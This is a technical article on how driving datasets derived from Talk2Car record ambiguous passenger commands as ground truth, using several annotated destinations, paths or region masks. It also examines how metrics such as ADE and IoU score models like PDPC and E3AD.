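# Several annotated destinations and paths as ground truth for ambiguous driving commands

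## Driving commands with more than one acceptable answer

A self-driving car that accepts commands in ordinary language has to turn a sentence into a motion, such as stopping at a place, entering a lane or following a path. Researchers train and test programs that predict what the car should do, using datasets that pair recorded street scenes with commands and answers marked by people. The passenger in this research usually has a route already and wants to depart from it. According to the Talk2Car dataset's website, passengers typically do this because they change their minds, want to make an unexpected stop or would rather park in another spot. Many such commands have more than one acceptable answer, and datasets differ in how much of this variety they record.

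The command "Park near him" can have more than one acceptable answer. Grujicic, Deruyttere and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Physical World Destinations for Commands Given to Self-Driving Cars*, illustrate their method with a slightly longer version, in which the passenger explains that Joe said to meet him near the sidewalk. Suppose two men are standing some way apart on the pavement, and there are several free spaces along the kerb. The ego car (the car that receives the command and whose motion a program predicts) is approaching. If five people each mark on a map where it should stop, their marks will probably differ, and there are four possible reasons.

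### Four sources of disagreement

Annotators may disagree about which object in the scene a command refers to, a problem called referential ambiguity. Deruyttere, Milewski and Moens (2021) give a simple example in *Giving Commands to a Self-Driving Car*: the command is "Pick up that person", two people are in view, and the program gives each a probability of 50%. A longer description helps only if it fits just one person, so "the man in the blue shirt" is still ambiguous when two men wear blue shirts. Passengers also rely on phrases such as "right here" and "over there", which, as *Vision and Language* (2026) notes, can be clear to a human but ambiguous to a model.

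Annotators who agree on which man is meant may still choose different manoeuvres. "Park" can mean pulling into a space and staying there, or stopping just long enough for Joe to get in. If Joe is across the road, one annotator may turn the car round and another may stop opposite him. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026), which is not about driving, makes the same distinction between referential ambiguity and what it calls execution ambiguity, where the object is clear but the verb has several incompatible meanings. Its example is "deal with the cup", which could mean setting the cup upright, moving it or throwing it away. Annotators who choose different men or different manoeuvres are choosing different readings, or interpretations, of the command.

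A command can also leave latitude, meaning that several outcomes would satisfy the passenger. For example, annotators may agree that Joe is the man by the bus stop and that the car should pull in and wait, but there may be one free space just before him and another just past him. They may then mark different spaces even though they agree on what the passenger wants.

Finally, both annotators and command writers make mistakes. An annotator may slip with the mouse or underestimate a distance on the map. In one Talk2Car command, the passenger says "There's my mum, on the right!" about a woman on the left of the image. An annotator who takes "on the right" literally may choose a different woman, and the resulting disagreement looks just like referential ambiguity.

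These cases differ in what the passenger would accept. Under latitude, the passenger would accept every mark. When the man or the manoeuvre is in doubt, the passenger has one reading in mind, and a mark made under another reading is wrong for that passenger even though the annotator read the sentence competently. A mistaken mark fits no sensible reading. The annotation spread, meaning the differences among the marks, does not show which of these has happened. Two marks beside one man and a third beside the other could come from a real ambiguity or from one careless annotator. Distance is also a poor clue, because two equally good spaces may lie fifteen metres apart on either side of a driveway, while two men may stand so close together that confusing them hardly changes where the car stops. The sources of spread can also combine, as when two men with two free spaces each make four defensible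 places to park.

### Ground truth and the single recorded answer

Ground truth is the answer recorded as correct in a dataset. Traffic signs and pedestrians mostly pose no problem, because there is a fact about what the camera recorded. But the ground truth for a command like "park near him" is a person's choice, and if the dataset includes only one choice, every other acceptable answer counts as an error.

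Measuring error as the distance from a single annotated destination can rank an impossible answer above an acceptable one. Suppose Joe is standing at the kerb with a delivery van parked directly in front of him, and there are free spaces centred 6 metres before him and 6 metres past him along the kerb. The only annotator marked the space before him. A program that picks the space past him is then 12 metres off, while a program that proposes stopping on top of the van has half that error, even though no car could stop there.

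Collecting more answers does not cure this if the program must still output a single point. The usual way to train a neural network to predict a position is to minimise the squared distance to the recorded answers. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, showed that a sufficiently flexible network, given enough data, then learns the average of the answers for each input, and he pointed out that the average of several correct answers need not itself be correct. If half the annotators choose −6 and half choose +6, the expected squared error of a prediction *x* is

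½(*x* + 6)² + ½(*x* − 6)² = *x*² + 36,

which is smallest at *x* = 0, where the van is. The remaining 36 is the variance of the answers themselves, and no further training reduces it.

Bishop's remedy was to have the network predict a probability distribution over answers. On a map, such a prediction looks like a heatmap: it can be bright at both free spaces and dark on the van. A common form is the Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves,

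*p*(*y*) = π₁φ₁(*y*) + π₂φ₂(*y*) + … + πₘφₘ(*y*),

where *y* is a position, each φ is a bell curve with its own centre and width, and the weights π add up to 1. The network computes the centres, widths and weights afresh for each scene and command. Two narrow curves of equal weight, one on each space, describe the kerb example well, and no single bell curve can.

A distribution still doesn't show the reason for its shape. If two peaks represent two free spaces beside one man, the car can take either, but if they represent two different men, a random choice will be wrong about half the time. When Grujicic and colleagues left the object a command referred to out of their model's input, and the command was to park next to a particular man, the model tended to assign high probability near every person on the map. The heatmap reflected the model's uncertainty reasonably well, even though the passenger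 meant only one man.

### Measures

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) scores a predicted distribution by the negative logarithm of the probability density that the program gave to the recorded answer, −log *p*(*y*). The loss is low when the density at the annotator's mark is high, and it grows without limit as that density approaches zero. With natural logarithms, a density ten times higher at the mark lowers the loss by about 2.3. When several annotators have marked the same command, Grujicic and colleagues average the loss over all the marks.

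Average displacement error, or ADE, is a distance in metres, and the name covers two different calculations. In path prediction it compares two paths over time. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) gives the standard definition,

ADE = (1/*T*) Σₜ ‖ŷₜ − yₜ‖,

where ŷₜ is the predicted position at time step *t*, yₜ is the recorded position at that same step, and *T* is the number of steps. Timing therefore counts as well as shape: a car that follows exactly the recorded line, but always two metres behind, has an ADE of 2 metres. In Talk2Car-Destination, the dataset of Grujicic and colleagues, time plays no part. The evaluation draws sample end points from the predicted distribution, measures how far each one lies from the closest destination that an annotator marked, and averages those distances.

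Both kinds of ADE normally belong to open-loop evaluation, which compares a prediction with a recording and never lets the prediction drive the car. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), for example, a model proposes six paths, each 6.4 seconds long, for every recorded clip. The score is the path ADE of the proposal closest to the logged drive, so the model gets six attempts at matching one human answer. According to the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), open-loop tests need few resources and are reproducible, but they cannot measure accumulating errors, interaction with other road users or the ability to recover, because the model's actions never change what happens next. For "park near him", an open-loop test can show that a predicted stop lies four metres from a mark, but not what the car would do if another driver took the space first.

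### nuScenes and Talk2Car

The street scenes behind much of this work come from *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a general driving dataset without passenger commands. Its creators drove two small electric cars through Boston and Singapore, each with six cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distance). They picked 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each by hand, looking for dense traffic, rare objects and difficult manoeuvres. Annotators then drew three-dimensional boxes around objects of 23 classes. An annotated moment contains on average 7 pedestrians and 20 vehicles around the car, so "him" or "that car" in a command could often refer to several of them. Traffic drives on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore, so the kerb that the car can easily reach differs between the two cities.

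Deruyttere, Vandenhende and colleagues (2019) added the commands in *Talk2Car*. They hired five workers per video through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each worker watched the full 20 seconds from the front camera, chose a moment that seemed interesting, selected one object that already had a nuScenes box, and typed a command referring to it. Workers could word the command freely as long as a car could follow a path based on it. Two reviewers had to approve each command and its box, and workers earned a bonus for each approval to encourage varied and meaningful commands.

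The dataset has 11,959 commands for 850 of the videos. The other 150 videos form the nuScenes test set, whose boxes are not public. The training set has 8,349 commands, the validation set 1,163 and the test set 2,447, and all commands from one video are in the same set. The commands average 11 words and sound conversational, as in "Yeah that would be my son on the stairs next to the bus." Because the workers typed the commands, the data lack the misheard words that a spoken interface would add.

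The workers wrote these commands from video after the nuScenes drives, so the drivers never heard them. Because the car's recorded path isn't a response to the command, researchers have to ask new annotators where the car should have gone.

### What the one-object rule removes

Every Talk2Car command refers to exactly one object, and the task is to find that object in the image. The program outputs a rectangle, which counts as correct if its overlap with the true rectangle is more than half of the area the two cover together. Deruyttere and colleagues limited each command to one object to reduce the complexity of the task. The restriction also made the benchmark durable, and *Think Before You Drive* (2025) still tests on it. The best of the seven methods that Deruyttere and colleagues tried found the right object for 50.5% of the test commands. *Commands 4 Autonomous Vehicles (C4AV) Workshop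 Summary* (Vandenhende, Grujicic and colleagues, 2020) describes a public challenge with the same scoring rule. One of the challenge's leading models reached 71.0%, according to figures that Grujicic and colleagues later listed.

The rule that each command must refer to exactly one object excludes commands like "pull over somewhere quiet," which refers to none, and "stop by those people," which refers to several. The rule allows other commands, but their annotations leave out part of what the passenger said. When a passenger asks to park "behind the silver car, next to that lamppost," both objects narrow down the place, but only the silver car counts as the answer.

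Since the worker chose the object before writing the sentence, the dataset always contains what the writer meant, but a stranger might not be able to work it out from the sentence. A reviewer who sees the sentence and box together can confirm that they fit, but this is easier than finding the object from the words alone, and "park near him" could pass the review with two men in view. Deruyttere and colleagues built test subsets around ambiguous objects, by which they mean scenes with several objects of the same category. Images contain an average of 4.27 objects in the same category as the one the passenger meant, including that object. They focus on commands that a careful reading can resolve, such as those with a description like "the biker with the red jacket". When a careful reading cannot resolve the command, the dataset still has only one correct box. A program that rates both men at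 50% must pick one, and it gets either full credit or none, even though the words do not determine which man is meant.

Talk2Car relies on each command's writer to identify the object it refers to, and reviewers catch some of the mistakes. The ground truth does not include the manoeuvre or the stopping place, because the box around Joe is the same whether the car stops before him, stops past him or turns round to reach him. In 2019, Deruyttere and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset allowed only one object at a time and had neither paths for the car to follow nor dialogues for ambiguous commands, and planned to add both. Destinations came first, in Talk2Car-Destination, where three annotators per command mark where the ego car should end up.

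## Talk2Car-Destination and Talk2Car-Trajectory: several marked answers to one command

Grujicic and colleagues kept all three destinations that crowd workers marked for each command in Talk2Car-Destination, so the dataset records some of the variety that would be lost with a single answer. The destinations vary less than they would if each worker had interpreted the command independently, because the workers did not have to work out which object the passenger meant.

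### How the workers marked a destination

The workers, hired through Amazon Mechanical Turk, saw a command's text, the front camera image and a top-down view of the street. Boxes from nuScenes marked the objects in the scene. A yellow box marked the one the command's writer had selected when Deruyttere and colleagues collected Talk2Car, so a worker who read "get behind this silver SUV" did not have to look for the SUV.

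Each worker placed a rectangle on the view from above to show where the ego car should be after carrying out the command. The annotation tool also showed this rectangle in the camera picture. Workers then chose the command's intent from a fixed list of 17 manoeuvres, such as "park", "stop", "follow" and "overtake", with "other" as a last resort.

An intent became the label if two of the three workers chose it. If all three chose differently, Grujicic and colleagues asked more workers until one intent had a majority. Stopping and parking are the most common labels, at about 19% of the test commands each, and following comes next at 10%. "Other" makes up no more than 0.6% of any part of the dataset.

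After the annotation, the researchers rotated each map so that the ego car faces right and cropped it to 120 by 80 metres. The map extends 113 metres ahead of the car, 40 metres to either side and only 7 metres behind. They removed the roughly 0.5% of commands that referred to an object outside this area. That left 8,301 commands for training, 1,159 for validation and 2,439 for testing, with nearly 36,000 marked destinations in all. The average destination is 26.5 metres from the car.

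### What the three marks can disagree about

If two men are standing on the pavement and the passenger says "park near him", all three workers see a yellow box around the same man, and they will mark places near him. The spread of annotations in Talk2Car-Destination therefore does not show how ambiguous the reference is. A command that nobody could resolve from the words alone may still have three marks within a metre of each other.

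The label records only the manoeuvre that most workers chose, though the marks can still reflect their disagreement. Suppose two workers take "pull up by Joe" to mean parking, and the third thinks the car should stop briefly in the traffic lane to pick Joe up. The label becomes "park". The third worker's mark in the traffic lane stays in the dataset, but the vote that would explain it does not. Extra workers vote until there is a majority, so a command that split the first three workers ends up with a label that looks as certain as any other. A split vote does not always mean that the workers imagined different manoeuvres, since "stop", "wait", "park" and "pick up" can all describe a car standing at the kerb.

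The annotations preserve latitude best, although three marks are a small sample of the acceptable destinations. If two free spaces are equally good and each worker picks one at random, all three will pick the same space a quarter of the time, and the other space will then look like a wrong answer. With three equally good spaces, the marks cover all of them in only 2 cases out of 9.

About a quarter of the test commands ask the car to follow, continue, slow down or overtake. Such commands often name no place to end up, so much of the latitude probably has nothing to do with parking spaces. One passenger in the dataset says, "Honk at my friend matt there as we pass." The car's destination depends on how long after the honk a worker imagines it, so two workers could agree about everything that matters to this passenger and still put their rectangles twenty metres apart along the lane.

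Two reviewers had to approve each original Talk2Car command, but Grujicic and colleagues describe no such check on the destinations, so a misplaced rectangle also counts as an acceptable answer.

They also report no measure of agreement between annotators, neither the typical distance between the three marks nor the number of commands that needed extra votes. One of their baselines gives indirect evidence. It picks points at random from the whole map, and 0.28% of them land within 2 metres of the nearest mark. A circle with a 2-metre radius covers 0.13% of the map, so the hit rate would be 0.13% if the three marks always coincided and 0.39% if they were always more than 4 metres apart, because their circles would then never overlap. The actual rate is slightly above the midpoint between these limits. For a 4-metre radius, the limits are 0.52% and 1.57%, and the actual rate is 0.97%.

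Three marks at the corners of an equilateral triangle would produce roughly these rates if the sides were two to three metres long. The rates are averages over all test commands, so they fit a dataset in which most commands have marks a few metres apart, but they could also fit one in which many commands have all three marks on the same spot and others have marks scattered down the street.

### How PDPC turns a command into a heatmap

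Grujicic and colleagues built a model for this dataset called the Physical Destination Predictor for Commands (PDPC), which outputs a probability distribution over the map. Before it runs, one program detects the objects in the scene and another chooses the object that the command refers to.

For detection they used FCOS3D, a neural network that estimates three-dimensional boxes from a single camera image. They preferred it to CenterPoint, a lidar detector, because passengers sometimes refer to things far down the road. The nearest FCOS3D box was on average 1.50 metres from the object's true position, compared with 2.64 metres for CenterPoint. CenterPoint was slightly more accurate up to 40 metres, where 83% of the objects are, but it found nothing beyond about 70 metres. It also confused object types more often. When the nearest box had to be of the right type, FCOS3D was more accurate at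 every distance.

The next program compares the command with each detected object. The language model Sentence-BERT turns the command into a list of numbers, and small networks convert this list and the visual features of each object into vectors of equal length. The dot product of the two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) measures how well an object fits the command. A softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. This program found the right object for 70.1% of the test commands. Even always choosing the best box would have reached only about 92%, because in the remaining scenes none of the detector's 32 highest-confidence boxes overlapped the object well enough.

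The pipeline discards the uncertainty about the object at this point. If the program gives one man a probability of 51% and another 49%, PDPC receives a single box, around the first man. PDPC can still spread its prediction over two free spaces beside him, but its input doesn't include the other man's 49%.

PDPC works on a stack of 15 images that show the street from above. Three contain the coloured road map, one shows the ego car, one shows the chosen object, and ten show the other detected objects, sorted by type. The researchers assume a detailed road map is available, and several commercial providers offer such maps. A convolutional network processes the stack at four resolutions, from cells about 1.7 metres wide to cells about 13 metres wide. PDPC then compares the command with every cell and gives more weight to the cells that match it.

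Each cell contributes one bell curve to a Gaussian mixture. The network predicts how far each curve's centre lies from its cell, how wide the curve is in each direction, and how much weight it gets. At the image size the researchers used, this gives 4,590 curves, most of which can have a weight close to zero. An ordinary mixture network needs a fixed number of curves, chosen in advance, whereas PDPC can use as many as a scene requires.

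In training, PDPC minimises the NLL averaged over the three marks *y*₁, *y*₂ and *y*₃:

−⅓ [log *p*(*y*₁) + log *p*(*y*₂) + log *p*(*y*₃)].

Suppose two workers marked the space before Joe and one marked the space past him, and the model puts a narrow curve of the same width on each. If the first curve has weight *w*, the part of the loss that depends on *w* is −⅔ log *w* − ⅓ log(1 − *w*), which is smallest at *w* = ⅔. So the loss pushes the heatmap towards the share of workers who chose each place. The space past Joe gets half the weight of the space before him, even if the passenger would be equally happy with both.

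### Results on the test set

The table gives the main results from 2021. The mean error is the ADE to the nearest mark. The last two columns give the share of sampled points within 2 metres and within 4 metres of a mark. Four metres is roughly the length of a small car.

| Model | Mean error (ADE) | Median error | Within 2 m | Within 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stay at the starting point | 25.62 m | 21.61 m | 0% | 0% |
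| Stop on top of the chosen object | 9.04 m | 6.07 m | 6.60% | 27.96% |
| Single point | 8.15 m | 5.52 m | 13.41% | 35.88% |
| One bell curve | 8.16 m | 5.61 m | 17.61% | 38.86% |
| Mixture of three bell curves | 8.08 m | 5.30 m | 16.82% | 38.42% |
| Adapted GoalGAN | 8.65 m | 5.31 m | 22.60% | 43.09% |
| Endpoint VAE | 7.84 m | 5.22 m | 16.38% | 38.83% |
| PDPC, base version | 8.21 m | 5.05 m | 28.45% | 47.56% |
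| PDPC, 32 heaviest curves | 7.82 m | 4.39 m | 29.88% | 49.51% |

GoalGAN and Endpoint VAE come from research on predicting where pedestrians will walk, and Grujicic and colleagues adapted both to take a command and a map. GoalGAN produces a probability map of the area, while Endpoint VAE generates a set of possible end points.

PDPC's advantage is precision, with more than a quarter of its points within 2 metres of a mark, about twice the share for a network that predicts a single point. But the base version's mean error is no lower than that network's, and it is higher than Endpoint VAE's. PDPC sometimes puts probability very far from any mark, and a few distant points raise the mean a lot but hardly affect the median. Keeping only the 32 heaviest curves and rescaling their weights removes many of these points. This trimmed version has the lowest mean error in the comparison, but it is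 only 2 centimetres below Endpoint VAE's, and the 95% confidence intervals on both figures extend more than 30 centimetres either way.

The mean error is a weak test on this dataset. A program that drives the car into the chosen object would have a mean error only 0.83 metres higher than that of the base version of PDPC. The mean error also does not show whether a car could stop at the predicted place. In three examples where the researchers compare PDPC with Endpoint VAE, Endpoint VAE's points are close to the marks, but in two they are outside the road. PDPC's heatmap stays on the road in both.

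The ability to predict several separate places does not by itself explain PDPC's lead, because the network with three bell curves did no better than the network with one. PDPC and GoalGAN, which have the highest shares within 2 metres, both make their predictions across a map of the scene, while the other networks in the table first compress the whole map into one list of numbers. This suggests that preserving the layout of the scene mattered more than allowing for several answers, although the models differ in other ways too.

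Another baseline can accept several marks but still misrepresent them. It divides the map into a grid and, to save memory, predicts separate distributions over the rows and columns. If the marks are at the near left and the far right, the model must also give probability to the far left and the near right, where nobody put a mark. This misplaced probability may be part of the reason its mean error was 9.65 metres, worse than stopping on top of the object.

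Trimming PDPC to its heaviest curves can remove acceptable answers, and none of these measures can detect that. For "Pull up next to that truck", the full heatmap has more separate peaks than a version with only eight curves. If the lost peaks were stray guesses, trimming improved the prediction, but if they were free spaces that no worker happened to mark, it removed acceptable answers. The score improves in both cases because it rewards being near some mark and does not require the prediction to cover the others.

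The error varies a lot with the manoeuvre. For the trimmed version, the median error is 2.9 metres when the command is to pick someone up, 3.4 for stopping, 5.3 for parking and 7.3 for overtaking. Overtaking may be harder to predict, or workers may have marked very different end points for it, since a car that has just passed another can reasonably be almost anywhere ahead. The published results do not include the spread of the marks for each manoeuvre, which would help to separate these explanations.

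A human score is missing for the same reason. Scoring each worker's mark against the other two would show how much people disagree, and so how much of PDPC's error a better model could remove. If the marks are typically two or three metres apart, as the random baseline weakly suggests, human disagreement cannot fully explain a median error of 4 to 5 metres.

### When the object is missing or wrong

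Grujicic and colleagues also trained a version of PDPC that received the command and the positions of all detected objects, but wasn't told which object the command referred to. The mean error rose from 8.21 to 13.95 metres and the median from 5.05 to 11.15. The share of points within 2 metres of a mark fell from 28.45% to 11.25%, and the share within 4 metres fell from 47.56% to 25.19%. This version's mean error was higher than that of stopping on top of the chosen object, so most of the information about where to go comes from the choice of object.

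This version produced the heatmap that was bright near every person on the map. The passenger had asked to park beside the man standing closest to the road, and when PDPC receives the chosen object, the heatmap concentrates in front of him. The command identifies one man, so the heatmap spreads to the other people because the model fails to use the description. If the passenger had said only "park next to him", the wider heatmap would have fairly represented the places the command allows. Talk2Car-Destination would still have scored it just as badly, because all three marks would be beside one man.

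PDPC can fail in the opposite way when it receives the wrong object. In one test case, the passenger asks for a parking spot near the second car on the left, but the program that chooses the object picks the first car. PDPC then predicts a sensible place to park near the first car. In another, the command is to get in the lane behind a truck, but the detector has missed the truck. The pipeline chooses some other object, and PDPC makes a prediction that fits that object.

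When the model chooses the wrong object, the error is hard to notice from the heatmap, which looks like a confident prediction for a different command. The distance score does not identify these errors either. A car that stops beside the wrong vehicle, 6 metres from the marks, gets the same error as one that stops beside the right vehicle but 6 metres too far along, even though the second stop might be fine for the passenger. The model chooses the wrong object for about 30% of the test commands, and the results do not show how much of the total error comes from these cases.

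Wrong objects may also have affected the training. PDPC was trained on the objects that the earlier programs chose, including the wrong ones, because a car on the road would have no human labels to rely on. When a program chose wrongly, the input indicated one object and the three marks lay beside another. Training on such examples would favor placing some probability away from the chosen object, and this may be one source of the distant points that raise PDPC's mean error.

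The researchers suggest showing the predicted destination to the passenger, who might then feel less uneasy about a car they do not control. The display would also let the passenger notice if the car was heading for the wrong vehicle. PDPC cannot ask beforehand which object the passenger means, although members of the same group had already built a separate system that does.

### From destinations to paths

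A destination does not determine how the car should get there. To stop beside Joe, the car might wait behind a bus or overtake it first, and the passenger may care which. *Talk2Car: Predicting Physical Trajectories for Natural Language Commands* (Deruyttere et al., 2022), by the same four researchers as Talk2Car-Destination, addresses this problem with Talk2Car-Trajectory, a dataset that pairs commands with paths.

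Later researchers have used Talk2Car-Trajectory to test much larger models. *E3AD* (Tang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built on Qwen2.5-VL, an open model that processes images and text. The system receives the camera picture, a view from above and the command. It estimates the passenger's emotional state from the wording, locates the object and plans a path. The researchers tested it on Talk2Car-Trajectory and three other datasets. Their table of path results does not name the dataset, but it is probably Talk2Car-Trajectory because the baselines include PDPC.

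ADE in this table is the version for paths, and the end-point error is the distance between the final positions of the two paths.

| Model | ADE | End-point error | Within 2 m | Within 4 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A* search with a PDPC destination | 5.35 m | 8.22 m | 25.95% | 46.41% |
| PTPC | 4.54 m | 7.75 m | 24.46% | 45.55% |
| FSDrive, fine-tuned | 5.02 m | 10.45 m | 17.10% | 27.85% |
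| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 12.51 m | 25.85 m | 1.18% | 3.13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 14.07 m | 27.96 m | 1.89% | 4.50% |
| E3AD | 3.88 m | 6.64 m | 36.21% | 55.62% |

A* is a standard algorithm from 1968 that finds the shortest route to a given goal. Combined with PDPC, it ends on average 8.22 metres from the recorded end point, almost exactly PDPC's mean destination error in 2021. PTPC is the strongest baseline on ADE, and E3AD's ADE is 0.66 metres (about 15%) lower. Tang and colleagues cite the Talk2Car-Destination paper for PTPC, but that paper contains no model of that name, so PTPC is probably the path model from 2022.

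The two Qwen models were not trained on this task, and their end points are about as far off as those of the Talk2Car-Destination baseline that stays at the starting point, which had a mean error of 25.62 metres. These are open models from 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what the strongest models could do by late 2026. The scores do show that a general ability to describe pictures did not carry over to placing a car on a map.

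Systems have become better at finding the right object as well as at predicting paths. E3AD locates the object for 80.12% of the Talk2Car test commands, about ten percentage points more than the program that supplied PDPC. The view from above seems to matter most for predicting paths. Without it, the ADE rises from 3.88 to 4.27 metres. Removing the emotion model raises it only to 3.93 metres, an increase smaller than the 0.10-metre margin on the full system's score.

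Tang and colleagues also measure how far apart two paths are regardless of timing, by averaging the distance from each path to the other. By this measure, E3AD's error is 1.86 metres, about half its ADE. Much of the ADE therefore seems to come from how far along the path the car is at each step, and less from straying to one side. Some passengers would hardly notice this difference, but it would matter to one who had asked the car to stop at once.

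E3AD's training treats one path per command as correct. Tang and colleagues note that driving datasets typically supply only a single path for each command, with no ranking of better and worse paths, so they create a ranking artificially. A language model rewrites each command in different tones while keeping its goal. The researchers take the version whose tone differs most from the original, have E3AD plan a path for it, and train E3AD to prefer the recorded path to this new one. No person has judged the new path to be worse. It may be a gentler or brisker way of doing what the passenger asked, in which case the training treats an acceptable path as an error. This stage has a small effect on accuracy, and without it the ADE is 3.96 metres.

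Changing the tone of a command can also change the manoeuvre. In one example, E3AD plans a lane change for a neutrally worded command, but stays in its lane when the passenger adds "Be more cautious". The researchers present this as a success because the car has adapted to a nervous passenger. It is a success if the passenger is happy to stay behind a slow car, but not if they wanted the car to change lanes carefully. A path recorded for the neutral command does not show which the passenger wanted.

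Tang and colleagues, who presented the work at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, also asked people to judge the results. 217 participants watched clips from five systems without being told which was which, and ranked them on how well they followed the command, safety, comfort and other qualities. E3AD received the most first places in most categories. Participants could approve of a path that no annotator had drawn, whereas measuring the distance from recorded paths penalizes such a path. However, the participants hadn't given the commands themselves, so they had to guess what the passenger meant.

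## Talk2Car-RegSeg: marking every acceptable stretch of road

If a car stops in a good space that no annotator marked, any score based on distance to the marks counts the stop as an error. Rufus, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Grounding Linguistic Commands to Navigable Regions*, tried to avoid this by marking areas instead of points. Their dataset, Talk2Car-RegSeg, pairs each Talk2Car command with a mask, a set of pixels in the front camera image that should cover all the road where the car could go to carry out the command. Any point inside the mask is correct, whereas Talk2Car-Destination gives three end points per command.

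If Joe is standing behind a parked van with a free space on each side, a complete mask for the command "park near him" covers both spaces but not the van. A program that chooses either space is then fully correct.

### Drawing and checking the regions

Rufus and colleagues drew the regions themselves, using a tool that showed the image, the command and the Talk2Car box around the object the command refers to. They included the box "to resolve ambiguities". As in Talk2Car-Destination, the annotators didn't have to work out which object the passenger meant, so a command that could refer to either of two men still has a region beside only one of them.

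Three students then reviewed the masks, with instructions to check that each included all feasible regions. A mask passed if at least two of them accepted it. Otherwise it went back with comments for another attempt, and this continued until every mask was acceptable. Reviewers can see at a glance that a marked area runs onto the pavement, but a missing free space is harder to catch because they have to search the picture for it.

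Rufus and colleagues wanted several people involved because a command can be carried out in different ways. However, the dataset merges their views into one mask, so it loses the spread of annotations that Talk2Car-Destination preserves. If one reviewer thought the car could also stop across the road and the other two disagreed, the mask does not show it. There are no published figures on how often reviewers disagreed or sent masks back.

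The training and validation commands come from Talk2Car. For a test set, Rufus and colleagues picked 500 validation images at random and paired them with new, simpler commands.

### Measures and results

The main model combines image features with the words of the command in a transformer, a neural network that can relate each word to each part of the picture. The model outputs a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and training pushes this number towards 1 inside the mask and towards 0 outside it. A simpler baseline averages the words into one vector before combining them with the image.

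The Pointing Game score looks only at the pixel with the highest output. If that pixel lies inside the mask, the command counts as a hit, and the score is the share of hits. Recall@*k* is more lenient and counts a hit if any of the *k* highest pixels lies inside. The third measure, overall intersection over union (IoU), compares whole areas. If *P* is the predicted area for a command and *G* the annotated one, it is

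IoU = Σ |*P* ∩ *G*| / Σ |*P* ∪ *G*|,

where both sums run over all commands before the division.

| Measure | Baseline, validation | Transformer, validation | Baseline, simplified test | Transformer, simplified test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pointing Game | 49.78% | 58.03% | 66.80% | 76.60% |
| Recall@10 | 52.71% | 60.53% | 69.80% | 78.20% |
| Recall@100 | 56.92% | 64.91% | 73.80% | 81.80% |
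| Recall@1000 | 69.64% | 78.07% | 83.80% | 90.20% |
| Overall IoU | 19.88% | 22.17% | 29.28% | 30.61% |

Always pointing at the centre of the image scores only 5.07% on the validation set and 6.61% on the test set, so the models' scores do not simply come from regions straight ahead.

Rufus and colleagues take the Recall@1000 result to mean that the transformer approximately locates the right area for 90.20% of simple commands, since 1,000 pixels are about 0.5% of the image. This reading is generous, because a compact block of 1,000 pixels is about 32 pixels high, which can cover a long stretch of road near the horizon, and only one of the pixels has to fall within the mask.

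### Why a good point can come with poor overlap

Rufus and colleagues give the example of three free parking slots. A model that marks only one of them has found a correct place to park, but if the slots take up equal areas in the image, its IoU is at most one third. If only one slot is free, a prediction that covers it and two occupied slots of the same size also has an IoU of one third, but still counts as a hit if its highest-scoring pixel is in the free slot.

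The overlap is low even by this standard. If the predicted and annotated areas had the same total size, an IoU of 22.17% would mean that 36% of the pixels in each were shared, and an IoU of 30.61% would mean 47%.

Perspective also distorts overall IoU. On a flat road, doubling the distance to a small patch halves its width in the image and quarters its height, so the patch covers about an eighth as many pixels. Overall IoU adds up pixels across all commands, so a broad stretch of lane just ahead of the car can outweigh many distant parking slots. Grujicic and colleagues contrast these camera-view annotations with their own map, where a model can take physical distances into account.

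The Pointing Game gives each command equal weight, but small regions are harder to hit. On the test set, the transformer scored 88.23% for following, 86.59% for turning and 84.62% for changing lanes, but 75.12% for stopping or parking. Rufus and colleagues point out that parking masks are often small, especially when the slot is far away. Target size may therefore explain part of the difference.

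People also disagree about where a region ends. In *GENNAV* (Katsumata, Iioka and colleagues, 2025), 11 participants drew regions for GRiN-Drive, a later benchmark that takes its single-region examples from Talk2Car-RegSeg. Their regions had an IoU above 0.1 with the recorded ones in only 56.00% of samples, and above 0.2 in 36.40%. The participants first had to decide whether the image contained a suitable region, so some of them may have chosen the wrong object. Trained models beat the participants at IoU thresholds of 0.3 and above. The models had probably learned how the annotators tended to draw regions, which is a different skill from knowing where a car can stop.

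### What the simplified commands leave out

The transformer's Pointing Game score is 18.57 percentage points higher on the test set than on the validation set. The test images are a random sample of the validation images, so the scenes should be about equally hard. Most of the gap must come from the new commands and their regions.

Shorter wording explains only a little of the higher test score. On the validation set, the transformer scored 60.00% on commands of fewer than 10 words, 57.06% on those of 10 to 19 words and 52.00% on longer ones. About 78% of the test commands have fewer than 10 words, yet the test score is well above 60%. The rewriting must have made the commands easier in other ways too.

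One original command tells the car not to turn right after all but to "carry on straight so I can talk to that person". The simplified version drops the negation and starts with "Continue straight". Another command, "Wait for the moped to continue before we turn left", becomes "Wait for the moped to leave". For the original, the transformer marked two regions, one for waiting and one for the left turn. Rufus and colleagues consider both correct, but the car has to go to them in a particular order, which a mask cannot show. The simplified command avoids this problem because it involves only one manoeuvre.

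The score of 76.60% therefore applies when passengers ask for one thing in plain words, while 58.03% better indicates performance on commands as the Talk2Car workers wrote them.

### One mask for several meanings

A mask represents the choice a command leaves open well, as long as the annotators find all the acceptable places, but it does not rank them. If the reviewers judge that a space beside Joe and another twenty metres further on are both feasible, the two count equally, even if Joe has heavy bags. "Near" is also a matter of degree, but a mask has a sharp edge, so the annotators have to choose a cut-off that the passenger never gave.

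The mask also cannot show that two regions belong to different readings of a command. Suppose the words fit two men, each with one free space beside him. A mask over both spaces would give full credit for stopping beside the wrong man, while a mask over one space would count the other reading as an error. Talk2Car-RegSeg masks only one reading, because the annotators saw the box around the intended man.

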